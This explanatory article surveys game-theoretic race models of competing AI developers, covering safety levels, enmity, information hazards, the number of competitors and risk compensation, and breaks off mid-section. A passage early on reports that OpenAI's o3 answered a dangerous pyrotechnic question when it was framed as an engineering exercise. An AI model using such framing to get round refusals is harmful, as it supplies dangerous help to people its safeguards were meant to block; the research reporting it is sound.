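# Formal race models of whether competing AI developers share safety knowledge

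## The question and the parts of a race model

Race models of artificial intelligence (AI) are small mathematical games in which several developers compete to build a powerful system first, and haste raises the chance of a disaster. They descend from the patent-race models that economists began to develop around 1980, in which firms compete to be first with an invention. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, point out the main difference, which is that research in the older models did not create a danger common to all the competitors. Most researchers use race models to study how much safety competing developers will give up. The models can also help with the narrower question of whether a developer would share its safety knowledge with rivals.

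Suppose a developer finds a training method that makes its AI model both less dangerous and more useful to customers, and must decide whether to publish it. OpenAI faced such a choice in 2025. Its earlier models had learned to judge a user's intent and then answer in full or refuse, which worked badly when the intent was unclear. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that OpenAI's model o3 worked out how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same request was worded more bluntly. The paper's new method, safe-completion training, grades the answer instead of the user's intent. It multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a dangerous answer scores zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores low even though it is safe.

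To test the method, OpenAI trained two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and outside reviewers compared their answers to requests that touched on illicit behaviour. The reviewers judged 90 percent of the new model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the model trained to refuse, and found the new model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the other in 30 percent. The safety gain is small by this measure, although the share of clearly unsafe answers fell by a third. The gain in helpfulness is large, and it is the one customers notice.

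OpenAI published the method, though it had a reason not to. As *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out, stronger safeguards can make a model easier to deploy, so the details may be sensitive intellectual property that would help competitors. Leading developers declare that they work for everyone's benefit, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that they are private companies with an incentive to beat each other. Publication can also be partial. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates AI companies on what they disclose, companies often name the safeguards they use, but none describes them in a form that outsiders could reproduce. A developer does have a reason to publish, because a disaster at a rival may hurt it too, and sharing a good method with the rival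 makes that less likely.

A *safety method* is knowledge that makes an AI system less likely to cause harm and that one developer can pass to another. *Disclosure* means sharing a method with rivals, and *withholding* means keeping it from them. A method's *product gain* is any improvement it makes to its holder's competitive position.

### What race models have in common

The model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), built for the research organisation RAND, is small enough to show every part. Its players are two countries that want to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In other models the players are companies. Fudenberg and Koh's game has two, and the calculations in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of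 Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) use three.

Each player chooses how to divide its effort between speed and safety. In the RAND model, a country either follows a baseline path or accelerates, giving less priority to reducing risk. Gan's labs divide their computing power among serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and safety research. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm pick any speed from a full stop to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances by itself at a fixed rate. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which started this line of work, gives each team a *safety level* between 0 and 1, the probability that its system goes into use without disaster if the team wins.

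The *prize* is how much more a player gets by winning than by losing safely. In the RAND model, the winner receives A and the loser receives a smaller amount B, so the prize is A − B. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line. Instead, firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

A model also needs a rule for who wins. The *contest success function* is the formula that turns relative performance into probabilities of winning. In the RAND model, each country has an even chance of winning if both make the same choice. If only one accelerates, the cautious country wins with probability x, which is below one half. In the 2013 race, the team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. The *decisiveness* of a contest is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning.

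The risk of disaster distinguishes these games from ordinary competition. In the RAND model, both countries lose c if either of them accelerates. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake. This creates a *hazard externality*, because each lab adds danger to every lab's stake but considers only its own. Some models leave out this shared damage at first. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) begins with a setback that harms only the careless player, then checks that its results hold when the damage spreads.

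What a model predicts is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The RAND model shows how to find one. Take some invented numbers: A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3. If the rival accelerates, the cost c is there already, and accelerating as well raises a country's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5. That is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12, so the country accelerates. If the rival stays on the baseline path, accelerating raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.7, which is again worth 12, but now it brings on the cost c. Whether this pays depends on c. The general condition for accelerating against a cautious rival is

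(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is 8, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and end up with 62 each. Had both held back, they would have had 70 each. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*: every player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all prefer the outcome in which nobody defects. If c is 20, a country does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to accelerate if its rival accelerates. The game then has two equilibria, and both countries prefer the cautious one. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. More specifically, it is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

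An equilibrium can therefore be a bad outcome. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing labs pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, while a rule that bound all three and served their joint interest would lengthen that period to 69 months.

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt is disputed. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, models a choice between building superintelligent AI and pausing, and concludes that it becomes a stag hunt once disaster is likely enough. For a player who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10 percent chance of disaster. This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to come second. That does matter in the RAND model, where somebody is certain to develop AGI and a country that holds back may lose the race. The disagreement is therefore partly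 about whether restraint means that nobody builds the system or that somebody builds it a little more slowly.

### Four meanings of sharing

A developer that "shares information" with its rivals may be sharing any of four things. It may reveal how capable it is, such as the strength of its unreleased systems. It may reveal how carefully it behaves, such as how much it tests or whether it keeps to a pace it promised. It may disclose a safety method. Or it may publish a *capability finding*, knowledge that makes an AI system more powerful, whether or not it makes it safer.

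Race models mostly deal with capability and conduct. Armstrong and colleagues ask what happens when teams know each other's capabilities, and Fudenberg and Koh ask what happens when firms can hide theirs for a while. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) deals with conduct, and uses "cooperate" to mean keep investing in responsible development. The RAND model also deals with conduct, and in it restraint depends on whether each country can verify that the other is holding back.

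Researchers disagree about the effect of publishing capability findings. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that open science and open source code would bring competitors closer together, so a leader that paused or accepted a safeguard that slowed its system would risk losing its lead. Complete openness has the opposite effect in Gan's model. If every lab publishes every capability finding at once, no lab can get ahead and each bears the whole hazard that its research adds, so all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Most of the difference comes from the assumptions: Bostrom's developers share a great deal but still compete over the last steps, while Gan rules out any lead. Gan concedes that real releases come with a lag, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals.

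Bostrom is much more confident about safety methods. Openness about them seems "unambiguously good", provided a developer does not give away much else with them, such as source code or capability findings. This is of limited help with OpenAI's choice, because Bostrom is judging what is good for the world and expressly leaves aside what benefits a particular developer. Also, a method that greatly improves the product fails the condition, because whoever receives it also receives a better product.

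None of these race models lets a player share a safety method with a rival, though some could naturally include it. In Gan's model, safety knowledge is a stock that lowers the danger at every later stage. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Judging by the model's structure, a disclosed method would presumably add to the rival's stock, but Gan does not derive this.

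### To disclose or to withhold

An invented example shows how payoffs determine whether developers share safety knowledge. Two developers each hold a safety method that the other lacks. If both withhold their methods, each has a payoff of 1. Receiving the rival's method raises a developer's payoff by 3, because it makes the developer's system safer and its product better. Disclosing its own method lowers a developer's payoff by 1, because the rival's product improves and the lower risk of a disaster at the rival only partly makes up for that. If both disclose, each has a payoff of 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

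Mutual disclosure may bring an extra benefit. A disaster at either developer harms both, so the common danger may not fall much until both systems have both methods. If this benefit adds 2, mutual disclosure yields 5.

| Payoff to the developer (invented numbers) | Rival discloses | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer discloses | 3, or 5 with the extra benefit | 0 |
| Developer withholds | 4 | 1 |

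Without the extra benefit, withholding gives a developer the higher payoff whether its rival discloses (4 against 3) or withholds (1 against 0). Both developers therefore withhold and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both disclosed, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The extra benefit turns the game into a stag hunt, in which disclosing is better if the rival discloses (5 against 4) and withholding is still better if the rival withholds.

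Trust can make disclosure worthwhile in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues compare the expected value of cooperating with that of defecting, given the probability p that the other side cooperates. In the stag hunt, a developer should disclose if 5p > 4p + (1 − p), that is, if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to disclose. In the prisoner's dilemma, the condition becomes 3p > 4p + (1 − p), which no value of p satisfies, so assurances about the rival's intentions don't help and only changing the payoffs will. They note that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse.

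A larger product gain can turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the methods are more valuable commercially, so that receiving one adds 5 to a developer's payoff and giving one away subtracts 3. Mutual disclosure still yields 5 with the extra benefit, but a developer that takes the rival's method and keeps its own now gets 6. The table also assumes that both sides have something to give. If only one company has made a discovery, the other cannot reciprocate, and the holder has to weigh the fall in shared risk against the advantage it gives up.

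So far the developers have known the payoffs and reasoned from them, but not all race models assume this. In a game-theoretic model, each player calculates its best choice, taking into account what the others will do. In an evolutionary model, players instead copy strategies that have earned others more, so successful strategies spread through the population.

Han and colleagues' model is evolutionary, with players who are always safe, players who are never safe, and players who start safe and then copy their rival's last move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a similar small set of strategies to reproduce how human participants behaved in a race. The choice of approach can change the prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, evolutionary dynamics can preserve strictly dominated strategies,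 which do worse than some alternative whatever the other players choose. Disclosure is such a strategy in the prisoner's dilemma above, so an evolutionary model could in principle contain some developers that disclose, even though a calculating developer never would.

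## How competition and knowledge of rivals set safety spending

How much safety a developer gives up in a race depends on how far ahead or behind it is, how much it minds losing, and what it knows about its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues combined these factors in one small model, published as a technical report in 2013 and in *AI & Society* in 2016. Several later models build on it.

### A race in which everyone knows who is ahead

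Each team has a *capability* c, the speed at which it could build a powerful AI without precautions. It chooses a safety level s, the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − η if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here η stands for *enmity*, or how much a team minds a rival's success. At η = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at η = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

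Now take two teams, a *leader* and a *laggard*, whose capabilities differ by Δ, and suppose both know it. Whatever safety level s the leader chooses, the laggard can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − η)s. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it the higher score and a payoff of almost s − Δ. Overtaking pays if s − Δ > (1 − η)s, which simplifies to

s > Δ/η.

A leader that chooses more safety than Δ/η will lose the race, and one that chooses less takes an unnecessary risk. The leader's equilibrium safety is therefore min(1, Δ/η).

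Although the laggard loses, its safety level affects the leader's, because the leader could add safety and still win if the laggard were very careful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that the laggard's safety level is 1 − η times the leader's. At that level, winning and losing are worth the same to the laggard, so it has no reason to cut safety further. As long as Δ is smaller than η, the two scores are then equal, and the leader cannot add safety without falling behind.

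With a gap of Δ = 0.3 and enmity of η = 0.9, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33, and the laggard chooses about 0.03. The leader wins, the chance of disaster is 67 percent, and the expected payoffs are 0.33 and 0.03. If both teams had chosen full safety, the leader would still have won, and the payoffs would have been three times as high, at 1 and 0.1. Full safety is not an equilibrium, though, because the laggard could cut its safety to just under 0.7, win, and get about 0.7 instead of 0.1. The leader would then make a small cut, the laggard would cut again, and so on. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet that continues until neither team gains from another cut.

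In this version of the race, the danger comes from teams having similar capabilities. If their capabilities are equal, they take no precautions, while a leader whose advantage is at least η can be completely safe.

### Teams that do not know who is ahead

The same model also covers teams with less knowledge. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A larger μ makes skill matter more compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 0.4, a team with no precautions therefore beats any team that takes them all, and if μ is 5, skill usually decides the race.

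Suppose first that no team knows any capability, not even its own. All n teams then face the same problem and choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth ηs. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which costs ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

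s = μ/(ηn),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. Ignorance of one's own capability sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to the situation in 2013, when research groups knew their resources and did not know how hard AI would be or which route would lead there.

If each team knows its own capability and nobody else's, its safety rises with its capability c:

s = c/(ηn − η + 1).

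If all teams have full information, the leader sets its safety level to min(1, Δ/η), and the overall risk is an average over the possible random values of the gap Δ. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the 2013 formulas.

| Capability range and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.4, η = 0.5 | 60% | 82% | 73% |
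| μ = 2, η = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| μ = 1.44, η = 0.9 | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row. The formulas show that this holds for each team. Since η is at most 1, even the strongest possible team, with c = μ, chooses no more safety when it knows its capability than when it does not. One reason is that a team that knows it is weak takes large risks, because it rarely wins and so rarely suffers from them. The other is that strong teams use part of their advantage to be safer, which brings the scores closer together. A team can then overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety, so strong teams also feel pressure to cut.

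Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when capability matters a lot, but it can be safer when capability matters little and enmity is low, as in the first row. With private knowledge, a dangerous outcome needs a winner of low capability, which can happen only if every team is weak. The chance of this shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ as μ grows. With public knowledge, it is enough that the second team is close behind the first, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ.

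Armstrong and colleagues call this an *information hazard*, a term for harm that comes from knowing something true. They conclude that teams should share more about their capabilities when capability and enmity are low, and otherwise keep them private. They add that secrecy can get in the way of the trust teams need to reach any agreement.

### Races that luck can decide

In the 2013 model the highest score wins for certain, and much depends on this assumption. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace it. Their players are two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system, and the expected payoff of the first is

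U₁ = s₁P₁ + (1 − η)s₂P₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the safety levels and P₁ and P₂ the chances of winning. The first term is the value of winning safely, and the second is the value of watching the rival do so. The contest success function is logistic:

P₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

Here k is a state's performance, its capability minus its safety level, and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each state has a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 65 percent chance of winning at m = 6 and an 88 percent chance at m = 20. As m approaches infinity, the state with the higher performance becomes certain to win, as in the 2013 race.

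When capabilities are public, there is exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies (that is, without randomising). It usually has no tidy formula, but the payoffs give a condition that shows how it works. If state 1 cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mP₁P₂ε, and winning is worth s₁ − (1 − η)s₂ more than losing. The extra risk costs P₁ε. These balance when

s₁ = (1 − η)s₂ + 1/(mP₂),

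with 1 as the ceiling, and the same holds for state 2 with the subscripts exchanged. In a very decisive race the leader is almost certain to win, so for the laggard the last term nearly vanishes. That leaves the laggard with 1 − η times the leader's safety, as in the sharper model.

Solving the two conditions for the earlier pair (Δ = 0.3, η = 0.9) at m = 6 gives a safety level of about 0.51 for the leader and 0.31 for the laggard. The leader wins 65 percent of the time, and the risk of disaster falls from 67 to 56 percent. The laggard's safety level changes most, rising tenfold, because cutting corners does less to improve its chances when luck may decide the race regardless.

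Luck matters even more when the two states are evenly matched. The condition then reduces to s = 2/(ηm), and with η = 0.9 each state chooses a safety level of 0.11 at m = 20 and 0.37 at m = 6. Below about m = 2.2, the contest is random enough that both choose full safety, whereas a tie in the 2013 race removed every precaution.

For the other two states of knowledge, Emery-Xu and colleagues do obtain formulas. Both use a function F(c), the chance that a rival's capability, adjusted for luck, falls below c. If neither state knows any capability, each chooses

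s = min(1, μ / (2η[F(μ) − F(0)])).

The term in square brackets is 1 when luck plays no part, which gives back μ/(2η), the 2013 result for two teams. As luck grows, the term shrinks towards zero and safety rises to its ceiling. If each state knows only its own capability x, it chooses

s(x) = min(1, ∫ F(c)^η dc / F(x)^η),

with the integral running over all values of c up to x. Without luck this becomes x/(1 + η), which again agrees with the earlier model.

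In both of these cases, making the race more decisive always raises the risk, unless the risk is zero. For public knowledge, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that a perfectly decisive race is more dangerous than one decided almost wholly by luck. They also prove that a race in which nobody knows anything is never riskier than one in which each state knows its own capability. An uninformed state has an even chance of being the laggard, so it cannot tell whether cutting corners would help or hurt it.

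Whether private or public knowledge is riskier depends on decisiveness, m. In a simulation with a capability range of μ = 1.44 and enmity of η = 0.9, private knowledge is riskier until m reaches 6, after which public knowledge is riskier. Under public knowledge, most of the risk comes from near-ties, which respond strongly to luck, as the rule s = 2/(ηm) shows. A state that knows it is far behind also stops trying to catch up, which makes everyone safer. Under private knowledge, a weak state does not know how weak its rival is and keeps taking risks, so its safety rises only slowly as m falls.

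Races at the crossing point are already quite decisive. At m = 6, a state that halves its safety level from 1 to 0.5 beats an equally capable and fully careful rival 95 percent of the time. So public knowledge increases risk only where cutting corners very reliably wins the race. For these particular values, the difference eventually disappears as races become more decisive. The 2013 formulas, which describe a perfectly decisive race, give a 49 percent risk under both kinds of knowledge.

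Nobody has measured m, the decisiveness of the race, for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is difficult to quantify and suggest using how certain the participants sound as a rough guide. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. Spending rose steeply, research became more secret, and the Americans went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere. If this reading is right, races become more decisive as they go on, and public knowledge of capabilities is most useful early.

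Their historical cases for the effect of knowledge are less convincing. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", and American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rapidly built more missiles in response, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. This fits the prediction that a state which wrongly thinks it is far behind will take risks. The Soviet satellite Sputnik revealed that the race was close and sped it up, which fits the prediction about public near-ties. But the cases were chosen to illustrate the model, and the missile race shows a build-up of weapons, not a drop in the safety of a new technology.

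### Knowledge of rivals and knowledge of safety

In these models, "information is dangerous" means that teams may take more risks when they learn their own or each other's capabilities. It does not mean that sharing safety methods is dangerous.

Learning a rival's capability changes a team's belief about the gap Δ and its chance of winning, but not how much performance the team must give up for a given amount of safety. A safety method would change that tradeoff. The players also don't decide what to reveal about their capabilities, because the modeller assigns them their knowledge at the start. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure of capabilities, and spying, to later research.

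Openness tends to look better in models of knowledge about things other than safety methods. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more trouble sustaining a safe pace when they can hide their internal capabilities for a while. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that the technology goes further when news that a rival has stopped travels slowly. The evolutionary models in which players react to a rival's conduct are not about safety methods either.

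### How bad it is to lose

The leader's safety, Δ/η, depends on enmity (η) as much as on the gap (Δ). Armstrong and colleagues point out that people can reduce enmity, for instance by building trust, merging projects or "sharing technologies or discoveries". The formula suggests that sharing helps less if it also narrows the gap. Suppose a leader with Δ = 0.3 and η = 0.9 shares a discovery, and the goodwill lowers enmity to 0.6. If nothing else changes, the leader's safety rises from 0.33 to 0.5. If the discovery also helps the laggard catch up, so that the gap shrinks to 0.2, the leader's safety stays at 0.33. This is an inference from the model, as Armstrong and colleagues do not work out how sharing affects the gap.

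Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add to the race model a pledge that the winner will give a share τ of its winnings to good causes. Losing then matters less, because every firm gets something from the donations. The firms behave as if enmity were lower by the factor (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d measures how much they dislike seeing the money go to those causes, on the same 0-to-1 scale as enmity. If they pledge half and d is 0.4, the factor is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. Enmity of 0.9 then has the effect of 0.56, and with a gap of 0.3 the leader's safety rises from 0.33 to 0.53. They also find that firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. The pledge works only if the firms believe that a winner will keep it, and a winner with enough power might not.

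Enmity measures how bad losing is relative to disaster, so a player who thinks disaster much worse than losing has low enmity. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study this case with separate values for losing and for disaster. Two states of unequal capability each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or race. In the model, pausing is safe and racing carries an assumed 15 percent risk of disaster. The loss from a disaster can be larger than the gain from winning. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a disaster −9, enmity on the 2013 scale is 0.1.

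Four situations can arise in this model. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If neither does, both race, which is most likely when they are close to parity. In between is a stag hunt, where each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause. In the fourth, the stronger state pauses because it is ahead and has a lot to lose, while the weaker one, desperate to overtake it, races and may succeed because of the leader's caution. Roussel and colleagues also find that states race more readily when they are more certain about what it takes to build superintelligence, much as decisiveness raises risk in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

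Competitors may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. A democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than it would against another democracy, because it has to respond to a rival that invests less in safety.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

So far only the winner's system has been able to do harm. This is a poor description of an industry in which several companies have powerful systems in use at the same time, and of technologies that need a series of risky tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's safety count as well. The probability of avoiding disaster becomes

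γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety),

where γ (gamma) lies between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 1 only the winner matters, as before. At γ = 0.5 both matter equally.

The players take less care when their own safety matters even if they lose, contrary to what one might expect. If neither player knows any capability, the equilibrium safety level is multiplied by 1 − η(1 − γ), which is 0.55 when η = 0.9 and γ = 0.5. With these values, in a perfectly decisive race with a capability range of 1.44, each player's safety level falls from 0.8 to 0.44, and the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 56 percent.

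This is because each player benefits less from its own safety. When only the winner's safety matters, an extra unit counts in full if the player wins, which is the outcome it values most. When both players' safety matters equally, half of that unit counts if the player wins. The other half counts if it loses, but then it protects a rival's victory, which is worth only 0.1 to the player at η = 0.9. Speed is still worth as much as before. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare safety in this case to a public good, such as lower carbon emissions, which benefits everyone but which everyone contributes too little to.

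If enmity is not extreme, a player that expects to lose has some reason to be careful, because its mistakes could spoil an outcome in which it still gets something. When enmity is low enough, the weaker players choose full safety. But the players most likely to win become less careful as enmity falls, and this outweighs the weaker players' added care. In simulations with public capabilities, risk rises steadily as the loser's share grows, at both m = 5 and m = 10.

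Emery-Xu and colleagues call γ the "safety-sharing" parameter, but it describes how responsibility for the common risk is divided, not a transfer of safety knowledge. They mention sharing knowledge twice. In the paper, they suggest agreements to share technology or make other transfers to identify weak laggards and keep them out of the race. In an online summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager write that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should worry more about the most capable competitors and give them reasons not to shirk, "for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader".

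No result in the model directly supports this policy suggestion, though it follows the logic of the extension, in which the leader's care falls most. The model has no rival that must decide whether to give the leader a method. It also does not show whether a leader that received the method would become safer or would keep the same risk and go faster.

### The number of developers

In the 2013 model, adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With μ = 0.4 and η = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises it from 60 to 84 percent when teams know no one's capability, including their own, and from 73 to 87 percent when all capabilities are public. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk if capability matters a lot. At μ = 5, the risk is about 1 percent with five teams and 3 percent with two, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team seldom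 wins against four others.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, each firm puts a larger part of its share into speed. The industry therefore moves faster and spends less on safety, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives.

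They also find that firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI only up to a critical market size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms still race. Dziuda says this is "because other firms are racing," as quoted by the university's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A firm that drops out still suffers if a competitor causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and have a chance of winning.

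Giving firms more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because those firms can invest in both speed and precautions. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Some published proposals would instead restrict computing power regardless of market size.

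Gan also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, provided that the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Polborn, who co-wrote the 2026 paper with two others, reached the contrary result a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In this model, every player develops its own version of a risky technology and chooses how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but at some critical level of looseness, which nobody knows, they trigger a catastrophe for everyone. The risk of catastrophe therefore depends only on the loosest player's choice.

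All players therefore choose the same restrictions. If one player were stricter than another, it could loosen its restrictions to match and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger, because the less strict player has already set the danger. This holds even if the players value victory very differently, and the player who values it most, relative to a catastrophe, determines how much restraint the group can maintain. In the 2013 race, the leader and the laggard can choose very different levels (0.33 and 0.03 in the example) because only the winner's system is used.

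Polborn then shows that the risk of catastrophe is highest with two competitors, as long as no player values victory more than it fears catastrophe. With more rivals, a player that slightly loosens its safety precautions is less likely to change who wins, while its loss from a catastrophe stays about the same. In one numerical example, players value winning at a tenth of the harm they would suffer from a catastrophe, and the contest strongly favours the strongest technology. The formula for the safest equilibrium gives a 42 percent risk of catastrophe with two players and 32 percent with five. If technological strength counts for a tenth as much, the risks are about 7 and 4 percent. Players may not reach the safest equilibrium, because complete recklessness by everybody is always an equilibrium too.

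The two results differ because safety requires a different sacrifice in each model. In the 2026 model, safety uses up resources, and splitting a fixed pool among more firms leaves each with less. In the 2025 model, restraint only weakens a firm in the contest, and there is no budget to split. Frontier AI involves both sacrifices, since safety research takes computing power and people, while limiting what a system may do on its own mainly makes the product weaker.

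Polborn's model also implies, though Polborn does not draw this conclusion, that a safety method does little to reduce the common risk if one developer keeps it to itself. However good the method is, the least restrained developer in the model still sets the danger for everyone.

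## How developers respond when a safety method is available to all

Giving a safety method to every developer does not guarantee more safety either. A developer that receives it can keep its old level of risk and release a stronger system, or release the same system sooner. This is *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. People who use seatbelts or bicycle helmets usually offset only part of the safety benefit this way. Developers in a race have an extra reason to offset it, because taking more risk gives them an advantage over rivals.

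Several race models cover how developers respond to a shared safety method. They start when every developer already has it and leave out the discoverer's reasons for sharing it.

### Spending the gain on performance

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe set out the *safety-performance tradeoff model* in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, which worked with Trager to turn the model into a web app, introduces it with a hypothetical puzzle in which researchers find a way to make many AI systems act on human values with little loss of performance. They share the method with every relevant company and government, but some years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

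The explanation starts from a curve that gives the highest performance a firm can reach at each level of safety. A firm that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system if no disaster happens. A safety method lifts the curve, so that every level of performance becomes safer. If firms kept performance the same, the whole gain would go to safety. But extra performance now adds less risk than before and still wins business from rivals, so firms move along the new curve towards higher performance, which can cancel the entire safety gain.

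In a simple invented race, two firms respond to a better shared safety method in a way that cancels its entire benefit. The firms choose performance levels p₁ and p₂, and firm 1 wins with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). The winner's system avoids disaster with probability e^(−p/S), where p is the winner's performance and S measures the quality of the safety methods both firms have. A firm gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium both firms choose p = S/2, so the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−1/2), or about 61 percent, whatever S is. If a new method doubles S, both firms double their performance and the risk stays at about 39 percent.

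Suppose that no firm can push performance above 2. Raising S from 2 to 4 still does not reduce the risk, because firms respond by raising performance from 1 to 2. But if S rises from 4 to 8, the firms would prefer a performance of 4 but must stay at 2, so the risk falls to 22 percent. Trager and colleagues' model gives a similar result. Small safety insights may have no effect, and total safety rises only when the methods are good enough to bring firms to the *performance boundary*, the level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive.

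This leads Modeling Cooperation to the odd conclusion that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety. Careless companies are already at the boundary, so they cannot use the gain to speed up. Cautious companies have room to speed up, so only a large improvement is certain to make them safer. The model leaves out the possibility that a method also pushes the boundary outwards. In that case, the group expects some risk compensation even among careless companies, though less than among cautious ones.

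Total risk can even rise above its old level. In this model, that happens only if the improvement works at all levels of performance and one particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and the outcome highly unlikely in practice. But other models produce the same reversal under different assumptions, so it may be less unusual than this assessment suggests.

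How much of the safety gain firms take back depends on how safety trades off against performance. In the 2013 race of Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. Suppose a shared method halves that loss and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The equilibrium safety level then doubles, and the teams give up as much performance as before. With two teams, a capability range of μ = 0.4 and enmity of η = 0.5, the risk falls from 60 to 20 percent, with no risk compensation. This result is an inference from their formula. It holds because cutting safety now frees up less performance, so a team must give up twice as much safety to go faster by a given amount. In the invented race above, by contrast, the method makes the next step up in performance less dangerous. The effect of a real method would depend on which of these descriptions fits it better,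 and nobody has measured that.

### Making a dangerous system just safe enough to use

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which rises by chance over time. At levels 1 and 2, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version within its reach, which is the most dangerous. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3, the technology is safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, the enmity between the states.

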